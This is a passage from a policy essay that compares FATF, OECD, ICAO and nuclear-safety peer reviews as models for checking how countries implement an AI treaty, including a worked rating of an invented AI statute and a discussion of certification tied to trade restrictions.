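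The country comments on the draft report, and the team meets its officials to discuss disagreements. FATF's members then debate the report at a plenary meeting and adopt it, with a list of key actions for the country to take. Later reports track its progress.

Reviewers must visit a country because its laws can be much better than its practice. Nershi (2024) notes that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's rule to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst.

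### Four systems compared

| System | Check of the text | Check of enforcement | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Grades on 40 Recommendations | Ratings on 11 outcomes | Closer monitoring, public lists |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | First phase | Later phases, with visits | Public criticism, repeat reviews |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Audit questions on legislation and regulations | Audit questions on staff, licensing and inspections | Other countries may restrict airlines |
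| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Country's own report | Questions from other parties | None |

Under FATF, national laws have improved more than their implementation. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. But A&O Shearman, summarizing FATF's own report on effectiveness, lists continuing weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting offences and in finding out who really owns companies. FATF puts countries on a "grey list" if they have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them. It puts the worst cases on a "blacklist", which in October 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

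The OECD group checks compliance with the anti-bribery convention in phases. In Phase 1 it checked only whether each country's law met the convention, and in Phase 2 whether the country's institutions could apply it. Phases 3 and 4, which began in 2010 and 2016, concentrate on enforcement. Officials from two other countries lead each review, and the country under review can't block the report. The group gives no grades. Enforcement is still rare. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, found in 2022 that only two of 47 major exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, actively enforced their laws against foreign bribery.

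ICAO auditors ask each state several hundred standard questions about its oversight of aviation, from legislation to the training of inspectors. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The world average was just under 70 percent in the early 2020s, and states scored especially low on having qualified technical staff.

The power to ground an airline belongs to ICAO's member states rather than to ICAO. In June 2015, ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand. That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until April 2025, after its own assessment.

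The Convention on Nuclear Safety has the gentlest peer review system. Each party writes a report on its own nuclear safety, the others send questions, and they discuss the answers at meetings held about every three years. The discussions are confidential and produce no ratings. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan took part in four of these meetings while the ministry that promoted nuclear power also oversaw the regulator. An AI treaty that copied this system would give other states little more than each government's account of itself.

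### Evidence that reviews change laws

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that FATF's lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She argues that international banks move money out of listed countries, which makes inaction expensive for those countries' governments. She tested this with quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly the money that foreign depositors and investors have placed with a country's banks, and found that they fell significantly when a country was on a list.

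In a conference draft, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran Morse's banking test. Gaps in the data had reduced Morse's sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and from 47 listed countries to 10. When they dropped the control variables to bring back all 47, the fall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment. A comparison without controls can't prove that listing has no effect, but the original result clearly depended on a small group of countries.

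Their paper doesn't retest Morse's finding about laws. That finding could hold even if investors ignore the lists, because officials may be embarrassed or local banks may lobby for reform out of fear of losing business. Other data suggest that banks react somewhat, since newly grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments. For an AI treaty, this is a reason to publish countries' bad results but not to count on investors to punish those countries.

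The OECD reviews probably helped to produce the UK Bribery Act 2010 by speeding up a reform that already had support. The group criticised Britain's old bribery laws in its first review, in 1999, and again in 2003 and 2005. After Britain dropped the BAE investigation, the group sent reviewers back. In October 2008 the reviewers warned that trading partners and development banks might have to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed the act 18 months later, 11 years after the first review. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had already recommended a new bribery law in 1998, and the BAE affair had embarrassed ministers at home.

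The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, doesn't grade national laws or publish a blacklist. After 28 years, only about two thirds of the convention's parties had reported complete legislation, whereas FATF's compliance figure more than doubled in ten years. This comparison only suggests that peer reviews help, because the two figures measure different things and governments had a commercial reason to satisfy FATF.

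### Rating an invented AI statute

Suppose reviewers visit a country three years after it passed its AI statute. The country has one frontier developer and a data centre with 100,000 registered H100 chips. The reviewers assess the statute's text using FATF's four grades and rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low.

| Duty | Text of the law | Grade | What the reviewers find | Effectiveness |
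|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Meets the treaty | Compliant | The authority decided all nine applications and refused one | Substantial |
| Chip register | Exempts buildings with military customers | Partially compliant | 21 of 300 randomly chosen chips are missing | Low |
| Incident reports | Meets the treaty | Compliant | The authority received two reports, but cloud companies describe 11 more incidents | Low |
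| Whistleblower protection | Omits volunteers | Largely compliant | The authority investigated all four reports, one of them after a long delay | Moderate |
| Penalties | Meets the treaty | Compliant | The authority found six violations and imposed no fines | Low |

The country is compliant or largely compliant on four of the five duties, but its effectiveness is substantial on only one. Reviewers who checked only the text of the law would have found the military exemption but missed the unreported incidents and the absence of fines. The reviewers learned of the 11 incidents only because they interviewed companies that the authority had never asked.

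An average score would also mislead. The operator could account for 93 percent of the sampled chips, an excellent result on most questionnaires. If 7 percent of all the chips are missing, however, those 7,000 or so chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five and a half months at the speed used for the MIRI thresholds. The treaty should therefore set a minimum rating for each essential duty, so that a country can't offset missing chips with good whistleblower protection.

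The follow-up should also treat the two kinds of failure differently. Parliament can delete the exemption within a few months, and other states can check the new text from abroad. But the country would need a second visit with a new random sample to show that the register works.

### What public documents can already show

Some of this comparison is possible without a treaty. For a November 2026 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and rated each country on every indicator, using five tiers from S (best) to D. They count the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements".

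| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and deployment controls | 5 |

The method makes some attempt to separate a law's text from its application. On the indicator for laws, a country with a binding AI rule gets a B. To get an A, it must also have taken regulatory action on a specific AI product. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh state that adopting a rule doesn't count as implementing it.

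But a country could get an A for its laws with just one provincial AI rule and one meeting between a regulator and a company about a product. France, Germany and Italy also each get credit for the same EU regulations. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, which penalises governments that publish little. None of the 130 questions asks specifically about a training threshold or a chip register, and the study excludes military AI.

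It also has a possible conflict of interest, because its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It doesn't combine the indicators into national scores or rankings, which is sensible given these limits. A treaty body could use similar questions to prepare for a visit, but not as a substitute for one.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes attaching trade consequences to reviews. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they had adopted its standards and could enforce them. One version would require countries to license developers, frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

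Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions usually require governments to agree to act, and each hopes another will bear the cost. These restrictions would instead apply automatically, and governments would have to act to lift them.

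Domestic regulators would do most of the inspecting, so the international body would learn fewer trade secrets. It could also monitor companies for small countries that asked for help. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could comply with world trade law, which allows measures needed to protect life or security. But if a country challenged a restriction, those defending it might have to show that it helped reduce the risk and that no milder alternative was reasonably available.

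Their evidence from aviation and finance is weaker than it looks. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, but better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of that. They also cite the rise in compliance with FATF standards from 36 to 76 percent, but acknowledge in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. Better evidence comes from a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which they cite for the finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims, though states may simply be keener to comply with treaties that make them richer.

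The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023. Customs officers can identify an aircraft's country of registration, but they can't tell which model helped write the software in a car. Open-weight models also cross borders without passing through customs. Restrictions on chips are more practical because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones.

More recent proposals, including the MIRI draft's chip ban and LaForge and Orr's market conditions, still rely on trade pressure but change who applies it. Leicht's doubts about market leverage would apply equally to a certification scheme without the United States. Trager and colleagues warn that the stricter version could unravel if a few key markets left.

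A yes-or-no certificate would also put reviewers under great pressure, since one bad rating could cut off a country's chip supply. Increasing the restrictions in steps would be better. A country that missed its first deadline might lose only new shipments of the largest chip clusters, and would face a full ban only if it refused a visit or failed to enforce an essential duty.

### Politics, powerful states and delay

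Governments bargain over reviews because they care about the result. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia since the 2022 invasion. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but didn't blacklist it. An AI treaty could adopt the OECD's rule that a country under review can't block the report. It should also require the review team's proposed ratings to be published beside the final ones, so that outsiders can see what the governments changed.

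A regulator can also score well and still fail seriously. The United States scored about 90 percent in its ICAO audit of 2007. The FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The audit checked whether the FAA had a certification system, but not whether its engineers understood the new flight-control software. Reviewers of an AI authority should therefore pick a few approved models at random and go through the evidence for each with the staff who approved it.

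FATF treats powerful states more leniently. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the countries it lists for serious deficiencies, apart from Iran and North Korea, as a changing group of developing countries and jurisdictions. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership but never grey-listed it. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2024 FATF raised the rating to largely compliant. A year later the US Treasury exempted all American companies from that law. Since 2024, FATF has used revised procedures meant to focus its lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. For AI, the greatest risk would come from the United States and China. Reviewing them first would be fair, but it would immediately test whether they accepted the system.

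Speed is the hardest problem to solve. FATF holds three plenaries a year and normally discusses two or three country reports at each. FATF (2023) planned six years for the current round. If training efficiency tripled every year, a compute threshold that passed one review would be 729 times too high by the next, six years later.

An AI treaty could separate the review of a law's text from visits to the country. The treaty body would check the text within 90 days of the law's enactment and after every amendment. Reviewers would visit countries with a frontier developer or a very large data centre every year, and other countries every four years. If 60 countries joined and eight needed annual visits, there would be 21 visits a year, at least twice FATF's pace. If each visit took six reviewers eight weeks, the treaty body would need the equivalent of about 22 full-time reviewers. That is affordable,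 but the reviewers would need the same technical skills that national authorities are already struggling to hire.
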